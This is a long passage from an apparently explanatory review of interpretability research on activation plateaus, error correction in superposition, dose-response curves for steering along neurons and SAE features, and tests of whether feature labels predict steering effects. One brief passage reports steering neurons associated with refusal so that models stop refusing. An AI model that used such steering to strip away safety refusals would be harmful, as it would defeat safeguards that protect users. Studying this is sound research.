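To find which blocks caused the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze blocks by replacing their output with its average over all the steps between the two prompts, so that they could no longer respond to the change. Freezing the feed-forward blocks eliminated the plateaus, while freezing the attention blocks made little difference. The softmax in attention therefore does not seem to be the source, although it could in principle produce a similar curve. The plateaus do not require LayerNorm either, because a version of GPT-2 Large fine-tuned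 to work without it gave almost the same curves. The feed-forward blocks were most sensitive to their input near the boundary, where their neurons also crossed zero at a higher rate. These results come from one rather old model, so the roles of attention and feed-forward blocks could differ in others.

### Why superposition may need error correction

Superposition offers one reason why training might produce plateaus. Overlapping directions give inactive features small false readings, as in the pentagon described earlier. If the network only stores features, it can tolerate such readings, but if it computes with them, the errors can grow from layer to layer. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, analyse networks whose features are either absent (0) or present (1) and which have to work out whether two features are both present. One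 neuron can do this for one pair:

both(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Suppose every reading is 0.05 too high. If only one of the features is present, the neuron computes 1.05 + 0.05 − 1 and outputs 0.1 instead of 0. If later layers perform the same operation, the error doubles at each one. After four layers it is 0.8, and the network can hardly distinguish an absent feature from a present one.

Using a separate neuron for every pair would also be wasteful. In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, each neuron responds when at least two features from a random subset are present, and the network averages the neurons that a given pair shares. This needs far fewer neurons but adds interference of its own. They therefore insert error-correction layers between the computing layers. They prove that one feed-forward layer can take features stored in superposition and return the same features with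 less interference, provided that the interference is small enough to begin with. For a single feature, a suitable function would be

corrected(x) = min(1, max(0, 2x − 0.5))

which turns readings up to 0.25 into 0 and readings from 0.75 upwards into 1. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) also identifies the accumulation of errors as the obstacle that confined an earlier construction to a single layer, and presents a method that eliminates it.

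A network with such layers should suppress most small pushes but respond to one concentrated on a feature. OLMo-7B, one of the models that Janiak and colleagues tested, has a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. At that size, a random direction of length one typically has a dot product of about 1/64 with any given feature direction. A push along a feature's direction therefore changes that feature's reading about 64 times as much as a random push of the same size, which has a small effect on many features.

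The proofs concern idealised networks with sparse, on-or-off features, and real features may be neither. Hänni and colleagues describe the plateaus in GPT-2 as only weak evidence for error correction. Plateaus could also arise without superposition, because a model must often give similar outputs for inputs that differ in unimportant ways to predict well, and that robustness might extend to small artificial pushes. The more distinctive prediction is that the network should be especially sensitive along its feature directions.

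### Finding a fair comparison

Heimersheim and Mendel had already tried to test this. Since they did not know the true features, they pushed one real activation towards another, assuming that two real activations differ in relatively few features. These pushes left the plateau sooner than pushes towards artificial activations did.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. The direction from an activation a to a target b is b − a, so the push removes part of what the model currently represents as well as adding something new. When they replaced this direction with the difference between two unrelated activations, b − c, the effect became smaller, and real and artificial activations gave nearly the same result. Heimersheim then added a note to the original report saying he was less confident in its finding about sensitive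 directions.

Both kinds of difference still affected the predictions more than directions drawn uniformly at random. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a uniform random push mostly misses those directions. A random control should therefore match the covariance of real activations as well as the size of the push. Otherwise, almost any direction taken from real activations may seem unusually influential.

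The evidence on SAE features is mixed. In GPT-2 small, Lee and Heimersheim pushed along the directions of SAE features that were inactive in the text. These pushes had more effect than uniform random ones, but whether they had more effect than pushes with realistic covariance, a more demanding control, depended on the type of SAE and how sparse it was. The response to pushes along the SAEs' reconstruction errors also began with a plateau.

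In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations by replacing each active SAE feature with another about equally rare. The plateaus around these activations were less pronounced than those around real ones. Preserving the angles between the strongest feature and the others reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. A combination of plausible features can therefore differ from the activations that text produces.

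Removing a feature also has a different effect from strengthening it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports an experiment that used an SAE on a four-layer transformer. It measured how much the model's predictions worsened when a feature's activation was either set to zero or doubled at tokens where the feature was active. The two changes are equal in size and opposite in direction, but according to Giglemiani and colleagues, setting the activation to zero had a significantly larger effect than doubling it.

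The correction function above would produce this asymmetry, since it returns 1 for activations of 1 and 2 but 0 for an activation of 0. Any other response that levels off would also produce it, so the result is not specific evidence of error correction. Because of the asymmetry, though, the damage from ablating a feature is a poor predictor of the effect of turning it up.

### Mixtures and the exponent p

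In June 2026, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) instead tested whether the network was more sensitive to each of two candidate features alone than to mixtures of the two. Its main candidates were contrastive directions. The gender direction, for example, was the average activation on sentences like "He ran home" minus the average on matched sentences like "She ran home". The paper used 33 of these directions, covering 14 concepts such as wealth and verb tense, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages.

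They pushed by rotating the activation a through an angle α:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · u

Here u is the part of the candidate direction perpendicular to a, scaled to length one. If a has length 10, rotating it by 30 degrees leaves a component of 8.7 along a and adds one of 5 along u, and the total length is still 10. The effect of a large rotation therefore cannot come from making the stream longer, though the rotation does reduce the component along a.

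In their main experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved, taking the median over 30 short passages of web text. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this distance exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they found the largest response along each direction alone and set the threshold at half the smaller of the two. The name is slightly misleading because this angle lies partway up the rise, and even a curve with no flat stretch would have such an angle.

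They then repeated the measurement for mixtures of the two directions in different proportions. The results are easiest to picture on a sheet of graph paper, with the push along "wealth" on the horizontal axis and the push along "gender" on the vertical one. For each mixture, mark the point where the plateau breaks, and scale the axes so that each pure direction breaks it at 1. The researchers fitted the marks with the curve

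xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p is 2, the curve is a quarter circle. Only the overall size of the scaled push matters, so a mixture breaks the plateau at the same distance from the centre as either pure direction. If p is above 2, the curve bulges outwards, towards the corner of a square. A mixture then has to go further than a pure push to break the plateau, so the pure directions are privileged. As p becomes very large, the curve approaches the square, and the plateau breaks only when the push along one of the two directions reaches 1.

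For an equal mixture, the distance at which the plateau breaks is 2^(1/2 − 1/p). This is 1 for p = 2, about 1.12 for p = 3, and at most 1.41. The last column of the table applies the formula to the median results for Gemma-2-9B.

| Type of direction | Mean p (95% confidence interval) | Median p | Extra push needed by an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
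| SAE, most active features | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components (PCA) | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |

MELBO directions come from a search for sensitive directions, described below. PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most. The differences between random texts are the strictest control because they are built much like the contrastive directions. The researchers averaged 30 differences between activations, but paired the texts at random so that no pair shared a concept. These directions inherit the covariance of real activations and still give a p of about 2.

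For wealth and gender, p was 2.40, so an equal mixture needed about 6% more push. Contrastive directions gave a p of about 2.3 across six models (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B). The result also held with different layers, thresholds, text sources and measures of response, and with adding a direction instead of rotating the activation.

Privileged directions matter for the theory because a response with p = 2 can favour at most as many directions as the residual stream has dimensions. Under superposition there are more features than dimensions, so error correction can favour all of them only if p is above 2. But the measured bulge is only 3% to 5%, and the fitted curves' typical error of up to 2% is large enough to matter. The evidence for privileged directions therefore depends on the consistent difference between hundreds of candidate pairs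 and the controls.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also dropped 210 of the 528 possible contrastive pairs, because their method makes the two directions in each pair perpendicular and would have distorted directions that overlapped much. The result therefore concerns directions that were already nearly perpendicular, and may not hold for features that overlap more.

The effect might be small partly because the candidate directions only approximate the real features. Gradually rotating the contrastive directions towards random ones lowered p from about 2.4 to 2. In a toy network with 1,024 neurons and between 4 and 16 times as many features, all of them known, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true features and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to them. A p of 2.3 in a language model is therefore compatible with a higher value for its real features.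 The toy network confirms that the method can detect error correction, but it is a poor guide to the values to expect in a transformer, because its weights are random and its cubed activation function suppresses small inputs by design.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the plateaus might reflect some other form of learned robustness. For example, real activations may lie near a curved surface, and later layers may move activations back to it after small deviations. This error correction would not need features with fixed directions. Such alternatives would change the explanation of the plateaus but not the difference between candidate features and controls.

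### Sensitivity as a way to find features

An SAE learns its dictionary from a set of texts, so a feature may reflect what is common in those texts rather than what the model computes. Testing how sensitive the model is to a push does not depend on the dataset in the same way. MELBO, a method Mack and Turner introduced in 2024, searches for directions without labels or matched prompts. It adjusts the direction of a fixed-length push at an early layer to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. The directions it finds often steer the model in interpretable ways.

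The same idea can be used in reverse, by starting with directions that probably correspond to concepts and measuring how large a rotation it takes for the network to respond. In preliminary tests on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, contrastive directions for Mandarin, gender and a change of programming language left the plateau at much smaller rotations than random directions did. SAE directions mostly behaved like the random ones.

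This is compatible with the p of 2.28 for SAE features because the fit for p scales each direction by its own plateau-breaking angle. A direction can therefore require a large push and still be more effective alone than in a mixture. The two tests also used differently selected SAE features. So neither a p above 2 nor an early response implies the other.

Neither measure identifies features by itself. MELBO optimises for a large downstream change, so a large change is not independent evidence that it has found a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They regard a p above 2 as apparently necessary but not sufficient for a feature.

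### From hidden activations to behaviour

Plateaus are good evidence for thresholds inside the network. They appear before the model has chosen a token, so neither greedy decoding nor feedback from generated text can explain them. A threshold may be spread over many layers, and its position depends on the starting activation and the direction of the push.

Distance measures how far a late activation has moved but not in which direction, so we can't infer from it alone whether the model's behaviour has changed. If the decision margin is small, even a slight movement within the plateau could change a greedily decoded reply. The hidden activations may also respond strongly without changing the reply if the margin is large.

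Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of change can coincide. For three pairs of dissimilar prompts, Janiak and colleagues also measured the logit difference between the top predictions for the two prompts, which followed much the same curve as the distance. But those paths ended at an activation from a real prompt, where the model was bound to make that prompt's prediction, and a steering push need not end at such an activation. An informal check on Qwen3 is closer to ordinary steering. The output began to change at about the rotation where the hidden activations began to respond, and the share of Mandarin tokens peaked near the peak of the response curve.

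The match may not hold for other concepts or prompts. Most plateau experiments change one token's activation and take a single measurement. Steering often changes many tokens' activations, and the model then generates a reply that feeds back into its input. The position of the plateau's edge also depends on which measure and threshold the researcher chooses. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim steered Gemma-2-9B from the prompt "The other day I met someone who", a 30-degree rotation towards poverty gave a continuation about a man with no money for food. A 20-degree rotation towards the feminine end of the gender direction gave one about a girl's earrings. These samples show that rotations of this size can change the text, but finding the angle at which it changes would require replies at many angles on many prompts.

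## Dose-response experiments on behaviour

To find the dose at which a model's text changes, researchers have to generate replies at many doses and score them. They also need a unit of dose that means the same thing across neurons, layers and models. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) proposes such a unit for pushes along a single neuron's direction and uses it to explain why some pushes switch a model into another coherent kind of output while others only break it.

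### A budget for each neuron

Each neuron writes one fixed direction v into the residual stream r. Liu adds a multiple of that direction, so the stream becomes r + t·v, where t is the dose. The neuron's budget is the length of the stream divided by the length of the neuron's direction:

B = ‖r‖ / ‖v‖

At a dose of B, the push is exactly as long as the stream. The relative dose is g = t / B.

Before the push, the stream is usually almost perpendicular to v, so the two form the short sides of a right triangle. The alignment between the pushed stream and v (the cosine of the angle between them) is then

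alignment = g / √(1 + g²)

Suppose that the stream has length 20 and the neuron's direction has length 2, which gives a budget of 10.

| Dose t | Relative dose g | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 3.1 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.95 |

Alignment is a sensible quantity to track because normalisation removes the stream's length but keeps its direction. In six models, the measured alignment matched the formula to two decimal places. The formula is just Pythagoras' theorem, so the match confirms only that the stream and the neuron's direction start out nearly perpendicular, and is not yet evidence about behaviour.

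### The trigger and the ceiling

Liu defines two thresholds on this scale. The trigger is the alignment at which the behaviour flips, and the ceiling is the alignment at which the output collapses into repetition or scrambled text. If the trigger is below the ceiling, there is a range of doses, called the control window, that changes the behaviour but keeps the text coherent. Liu admits that this "law" is close to a definition. It is testable only if someone can work out the thresholds before trying the doses.

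To find the ceiling, Liu took 24 random neurons in each of six models and raised the dose until the text collapsed. Liu measured collapse by the share of distinct word pairs in the reply, which falls when a model repeats itself. The five Qwen and Llama models collapsed at average relative doses between 1.37 and 1.65, while Gemma-3-4B collapsed at 0.31.

With a budget of 10, the model reaches a trigger at alignment 0.3 when the dose is 3.1. With a collapse coefficient of 1.5, typical of the Qwen and Llama models, the output collapses at a dose of 15, so the window runs from 3.1 to 15. With Gemma's coefficient of 0.31, the output collapses at 3.1, leaving practically no window.

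These are averages, and individual neurons vary. In the Qwen and Llama models, the standard deviation of the coefficient was about 30% to 37% of its mean, so a neuron predicted to collapse at a dose of 15 could easily collapse at 10 or 20.

Liu's explanation for Gemma is that nearly all of its residual stream's length lies along one dimension, so a push that is short compared with the whole stream can overwhelm everything in the other dimensions. This is plausible for Gemma but predicts little about other models. Phi-3.5-mini also has a fairly concentrated stream, yet it did not collapse until 1.38, and the correlation across eight models was not statistically significant.

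Gemma also normalises the output of each feed-forward block before adding it to the residual stream, which limits how much any one neuron can contribute. In such a model, raising a neuron's activation is a different intervention from steering along its direction. In Liu's tests, raising the activation never took the alignment above 0.19, while adding the neuron's direction straight to the stream could take it to about 0.9.

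### Three harmless switches

One neuron in Qwen3-4B switches the model's replies from English to Chinese. The model normally answers "What is a computer?" in English, but with a strong enough push it answers in Chinese. The switch occurred on all 12 test prompts, and it still occurred when the prompt told the model to answer only in English. The trigger was at an alignment of about 0.32 and the ceiling was at about 0.84.

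A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B makes the model multiply instead of add, so that given "3 + 4 =", it writes "3 × 4 = 12". The trigger was between 0.3 and 0.4, and the ceiling was again about 0.84. This is the cleanest case because a program can check the answer exactly, without another model to judge it.

A third neuron, in Qwen3.5-2B, makes the model call every simple sum "mathematically impossible", including 46 + 84. Its trigger was higher, at about 0.6. The output counts as coherent because the sentences are grammatical, but the model gives the same reply to every sum, so its output depends much less on the input. This could be either a mode switch or a mild form of collapse.

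As a control for the language and arithmetic neurons, Liu tested ten other neurons, chosen at random from those in the same layer with similar budgets. None produced the switch at any dose, and the model kept writing fluent English or correct sums. Ten neurons is a small sample, though, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of neurons that would produce the switch extends to 28%.

The language neuron's trigger also depends on how many tokens the model generates. At an alignment of 0.28, Chinese appeared from the first token on at least half of the prompts, but at 0.20 it took 96 tokens to appear on that many. Stopping every reply after 50 tokens would therefore give a higher trigger than stopping after 100.

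The product, in contrast, never appeared before the eighth token, and larger doses did not make it appear earlier. The format may partly explain this, because the model has to write "3 × 4 =" before it can write "12".

Liu also tested for the feedback described earlier, in which the model's own text keeps it in one language. After the push stopped, replies mostly stayed in Chinese, while the arithmetic mostly returned to addition. Liu then started the reply with Chinese text and no push. The model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none after a normal English opening. The language switch therefore lasts because of the text already written, and doesn't need the neuron to maintain it.

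### Contradictory verdicts from a fixed dose

Many experiments test every neuron at the same dose, which is a problem when neurons have different budgets. For example, three neurons might all be able to switch the same behaviour, each with a trigger at alignment 0.3 and a collapse coefficient of 1.5, but have budgets of 3, 10 and 50.

| Budget | Doses that switch the behaviour coherently | Relative dose when t = 5 | Result when t = 5 |
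|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 to 4.5 | 1.67 | Collapse |
| 10 | 3.1 to 15 | 0.5 | Coherent switch |
| 50 | 16 to 75 | 0.1 | No visible effect |

A researcher who used a dose of 5 for all three neurons would call the first destructive, the second a controller and the third irrelevant. No single dose would work for both the first and the third. Differences of this size are realistic, since Liu found that the length of the stream varies roughly tenfold across layers.

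The effect of changing a neuron's activation also depends on the direction of the change. One Llama neuron had seemed only to disrupt the text at a fixed dose, but by varying the dose and reversing the direction, Liu found a range in which the behaviour flipped and the text stayed coherent. The dose at which the text collapses can also differ between directions. For another neuron, Liu initially compared the dose that flipped the behaviour in one direction with the dose that collapsed the text in the other, which made it seem that the text collapsed before the behaviour flipped. Measuring both thresholds in the same direction removed the contradiction.

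### Which neurons to test

Researchers have to choose which of a model's hundreds of thousands of neurons to test. Liu uses contrastive screening, which involves running the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, ranking the neurons by how much their average activation differs between the sets, and testing the highest-ranked ones at several doses. Ranking neurons by gradient, the obvious alternative, can miss a component that responds only to a large push, as explained earlier.

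In Qwen2.5-3B, the top 20 neurons ranked by gradient included none of four neurons already known to control a behaviour, whereas the top 19 from Liu's contrastive screening included all four. But Liu had originally found most of the study's controllers by contrastive screening, so the comparison probably favours that method.

The generated replies are better evidence. The neurons chosen by screening changed the behaviour in 12% of neuron–prompt combinations, compared with 4% for those chosen by gradient. The harmless switches fit the same pattern. The language neuron ranked in the bottom few percent by gradient, and the arithmetic neuron ranked last in a pool of 61.

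This is evidence against one simple gradient method, which measures the slope of the next token's score at a dose of zero. Liu did not test integrated gradients and makes no claim about them.

Some behaviours do not seem to have a neuron of this kind. Liu also searched 1,200 neurons for one that would make the model answer in JSON (a structured data format) and one that would reverse the order in which it sorted a list, but found neither. The three harmless switches are therefore successes selected from a larger set of attempts, and a randomly chosen neuron or behaviour would be much less likely to show a clean window.

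### Testing the predictions

The most demanding part of the study tested the theory on fifteen neurons that Liu had not used to develop it. Before trying any doses, Liu predicted each neuron's ceiling and whether its window would be open or closed. The ceiling predictions had a mean error of 0.14 on the alignment scale, falling to about 0.07 for neurons in the first 80% of the layers.

Alignment changes very slowly at high doses, so an error of 0.14 in alignment can correspond to a large error in dose. With a budget of 10 and a predicted collapse at a dose of 15, that error would put the actual collapse at a dose of about 10 or about 40.

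The neuron-by-neuron predictions may also have added nothing. Liu printed both a predicted and an observed ceiling for fourteen of the neurons. Assuming a coefficient of 1.5 for every Qwen and Llama neuron and 0.31 for every Gemma neuron gives a mean error of 0.14, the same as Liu's predictions. The budget may still be a useful unit, since this rule relies on it, but the adjustments for layer depth did not reduce the error.

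The verdicts were even weaker. Liu was right about eleven of the fifteen windows, but always guessing "open" would have been right about ten. All fifteen neurons were associated with refusal, and Liu found that a model that stopped refusing often still gave no usable answer. The test therefore does not cover the harmless switches.

Two of the wrong verdicts came from neurons near the end of the network, where the push never changed the behaviour. Liu suggests that too few layers remained for it to have an effect. This fits the work on activation plateaus, in which the boundary sharpened gradually over many layers.

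The theory does not derive the trigger. Liu assumed a typical value for each kind of behaviour, and the measured values often differed considerably from it. An attempt to predict triggers from responses to small doses failed. On the measure used, known controllers in one model scored an average of 0.16, compared with 0.13 for random neurons from the same layers. One random neuron scored higher than three of the four controllers. A formula based on the curvature of the response also failed.

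Researchers still have to try different doses to find out whether a neuron has a window. The study is also a preprint by a single author, who works at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Its best-supported result is that doses set relative to the stream are easier to compare than fixed doses.

### Rising, jumping and falling curves

Liu mostly studied choices between two clear alternatives, such as English or Chinese. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, studied broader tendencies in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its feed-forward subnetworks for each token, so about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters are active at a time.

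Yap gave the model 50 tasks, along with tools to run code, search the web, read and write files, and ask the user questions. For each of five traits (autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference), Yap trained a simple classifier on SAE activations and converted it into a steering direction in the residual stream. Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls were questions to the user.

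The table gives the results for two of the traits. "Actions" are tool calls other than questions to the user.

| Dose | Autonomy: actions per task | Autonomy: tasks with no tool call | Tool eagerness: actions per task | Tool eagerness: tasks with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 22% | 0.72 | 52% |
| 2 | 2.10 | 30% | 1.48 | 58% |
| 3 | 1.92 | 36% | 4.00 | 26% |
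| 5 | 0.00 | 100% | – | – |

Autonomy follows an inverted U as the steering dose rises. The model first acts more, then levels off, and by a dose of 5 has stopped using tools altogether. Deference follows a similar curve with a narrower useful range, and the model collapses at a dose of 3 when Yap steers every token. For persistence and risk calibration, steering only suppresses behaviour, so the model asks fewer questions but doesn't do anything else instead.

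Yap describes the curve for tool eagerness as a phase transition. The share of tasks with no tool call rises up to a dose of 2, then falls sharply at 3, where the model searches the web compulsively (88% of its tool calls). But there are only three doses above zero, and none between 2 and 3, so the data are consistent with either a jump or a steep but continuous change.

The apparent jump also depends on the measure. When questions are counted too, the average number of tool calls in tasks that had any rose fairly evenly, from about 2.2 at a dose of 0 to 3.1, 4.3 and 5.8 at doses of 1, 2 and 3. This average may also be misleading. The spread between tasks was much larger at a dose of 3, presumably because a few tasks had very many searches. Results for individual tasks would show whether the model entered a new mode in some tasks or searched a bit more in most.

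One of Yap's scores is more clearly a problem because it counts a run as fully autonomous if the model never asks the user a question. A model that has stopped using tools altogether therefore gets a perfect score. The persistence and risk-calibration directions had the largest effects on this score, larger than the autonomy direction's, even though they mainly suppressed activity. Yap concludes that all five directions mostly affect a single tendency to act or defer, but the scoring rule could explain much of that pattern.

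The doses are hard to compare with Liu's. According to Yap, the push for tool eagerness at a dose of 3 was 12.8 times the "RMS norm" of the residual stream. If this means the length of the stream, the push was far above the level at which Liu's models collapsed. If it means the typical size of one number in the stream, the length is about 45 times greater (the square root of 2,048, the number of dimensions), and the push was only about 0.28 times that length. On the second reading, it would be much less surprising that the model still worked.

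Yap also steered autonomy at different stages and found a significant effect when steering only while the model processed the prompt, but not when steering only while it wrote its reply. Here, steering seems to have worked mainly through the stored results of processing the prompt, unlike in Liu's language example, where a few words of Chinese were enough.

### The useful range of SAE steering

In 2024, before either study, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic described a moderate range of strengths in which steering SAE features changed Claude's answers without much damage to its abilities. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites similar evidence for another SAE method, in which strengths below 50 preserved the model's capabilities and higher strengths increasingly damaged them. It also cites work on "anti-steerable" concepts, for which steering has the opposite of the intended effect,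 so increasing the strength doesn't help.

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using an SAE feature for the Eiffel Tower at layer 15. He found that the suitable dose depended on the prompt. When asked "Who are you?", the model claimed to be a large metal structure at a dose of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When he asked for business ideas, a dose of 8 had no obvious effect, while 11 produced a clear mention of the tower.

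Louapre then tested a range of doses on 50 prompts. Another language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for mentioning the tower, following the instruction and writing fluently. Below a dose of 5, the replies hardly changed. Between 5 and 10, mentions of the tower became more common while the other two scores fell rather abruptly. Above 10, all three scores declined, with replies like "E E E E E".

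The best compromise was a dose of 8.5, roughly half the length of the residual stream at that layer, but it was not a very good one. On 400 further prompts, the average scores were 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. Telling the model to mention the Eiffel Tower worked much better. Holding the feature at a fixed value instead of adding to it increased mentions of the tower without reducing the other scores. This may be because it counteracted other features that suppressed the concept, but Louapre did not test that explanation.

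If the feature's direction was roughly perpendicular to the stream, a push of half the stream's length gives an alignment of about 0.45, which is close to the triggers Liu measured. The ceilings match much less closely. Louapre's model produced mostly gibberish once the push exceeded about two-thirds of the stream's length, while Liu's average ceiling for Llama-3.1-8B was 1.46 times the length. The studies used different directions, ways of choosing tokens and tests for collapse, and it isn't clear which of these caused the mismatch. Liu expects the control window to apply to SAE features too but has not tested this.

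For Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest recorded activation. Louapre's best dose for the Eiffel Tower feature was less than twice its highest recorded activation, and doses above 20, about four times the maximum, almost always produced gibberish. He does not know why much stronger steering worked on Claude. One possibility is that the Golden Gate feature's maximum was small relative to Claude's residual stream, in which case ten times the maximum might have been a moderate change.

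### How much of the jump comes from the score

These experiments all turn text into numbers, and a crude score can make a gradual change look abrupt. Liu's arithmetic neuron is a good test case. The main experiment recorded only whether the model wrote the product, but Liu also measured the log-probability of the product as the answer minus that of the sum. This difference rose from −3.5 without a push to about −0.4 at its highest.

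If the sum and the product were the only two possible answers, the probability of the product would rise from 3% to 40%. The product never becomes the more likely answer, yet when the model writes freely, it switches to multiplication at an alignment of about 0.3. So part of the change is a gradual shift in the scores of the two answers, and the model completes the switch while writing, perhaps because it first writes a multiplication sign and then calculates accordingly. The comparison of probabilities is imperfect because the products tended to be longer than the sums, and longer answers usually have lower probabilities.

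For the language switch, by contrast, Liu reports that the score for the first token stays fairly flat at low doses and then rises more steeply, with Chinese becoming more likely than English at an alignment of about 0.25. Some of the abruptness is therefore present in the log-odds before anyone classifies the reply as English or Chinese, which is consistent with a threshold inside the network. But the evidence comes from one neuron and a dozen prompts, and measuring the later layers on a fixed text would be a more direct test.

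A yes-or-no score can also indicate a switch that does not exist. In Liu's search for a neuron that reverses sorting, the best candidate produced descending order on 2 of 12 lists. Both lists began with their largest number, and pushes along many unrelated neurons had the same effect on them. On other lists, pushes mostly scrambled the order. The coherence test can also give false positives. Chinese text has no spaces, so a measure based on repeated words cannot detect repetition in it, and a model that repeats the same few characters endlessly would be counted as a successful switch. Liu had to count distinct characters instead.

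The clearest example of a gradual response comes from Taimeskhanov and colleagues, who usually found an S-shaped curve when they steered models towards concepts such as joy, depression and evil. They tested eleven models, from a small GPT to ones with several billion parameters. They too labelled each reply yes or no, so binary labels alone evidently don't create a jump.

A likely reason for the difference is how the studies chose tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled many replies to each prompt, so a small rise in a concept's probability can show up as a few more replies containing it. Liu always took the most probable token, so each prompt gives only one reply at a given dose. If the prompts are also very similar, as simple sums are, their replies may all flip at nearly the same dose.

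The damage from steering was also gradual. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured it by how much worse the models became at predicting a million tokens of ordinary web text. They proved that, in their simplified model, the damage grows with the square of the dose when the dose is small. In the real models, the damage also followed a U-shaped curve around zero, then levelled off at very large doses.

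The damage curve always starts flat, because a push in either direction makes predictions worse, so a flat start is not evidence of a threshold. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* suggests that the same will hold for other scores that treat the two directions alike, so it uses scores that distinguish them. The upper end of the useful range depends partly on how much damage the experimenter will accept.

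## Tests of whether a feature's label describes its effect

A dose-response curve shows how much steering a feature changes the text, but not whether the text changes in the way the feature's label predicts. Researchers usually label a feature from the texts that activate it most, steer it once at a typical dose, and accept the label if the output moves in the expected direction. The Golden Gate Bridge feature easily passed this kind of test.

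A feature's label describes the texts that activate it, which the SAE's encoder determines, while steering adds the feature's decoder direction to the model's activations. A neuron's key and value weights differ in the same way. The SAE's training loss does not depend on how later layers respond to the decoder direction, so a label can describe the activating texts perfectly and still predict the effect of steering poorly.

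### What a feature reads and what it writes

Some features make sense only when we know both what text activates them and how they affect the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on text about business and competition, but makes the model write about war when amplified. The feature seems to promote "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

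Researchers have known since at least 2023 that a feature's label may not describe its effect. That year, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model to describe neurons based on the texts that activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues then found these neurons had no causal influence on the concepts in their descriptions.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three sources for a description: the top-activating texts, the tokens that score highest when the feature's direction is multiplied by the model's final matrix, and the tokens whose logits change most when the feature is amplified. They tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five.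 For the output test, they generated text while amplifying the feature and while amplifying each of two random features. A judge model then had to pick the set of texts that matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test, and the other two kinds did better on the output test, often by margins of up to 15% to 30%. This held for SAE features in three models and for neurons in a fourth. Combining the sources usually gave the best results on both tests. Neither test is very demanding, because a vague description can pass the input test if it raises the average activation at all, and the output test if it fits better than two features chosen at random.

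Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turned the distinction into two scores. Both start from the 20 tokens that the feature's direction most favours through the final matrix. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that ranks highest among all possible next tokens, with and without a large push:

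P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability of that token

output score = P with the push − P without it

For a token near the top of the ranking, the first factor is almost 1, so the score is roughly the probability the push assigns to the token.

One feature in layer 8 activates on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. Steering with this feature at high strength made the model write "school" over and over, as if it had just read "primary". The label still fits in a sense, but steering didn't make the model write the word itself. A feature in layer 22 showed the opposite pattern, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for words like "hair". Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

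Few of the 6,800 features tested in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to show the reverse, and those in between tended to score low on both. But the Golden Gate Bridge feature used to steer Claude came from the middle of the model, so a low output score doesn't mean a feature is useless for steering. The output score measures only the effect on the next token after one short prompt, and a feature that works through several later layers could easily have other effects.

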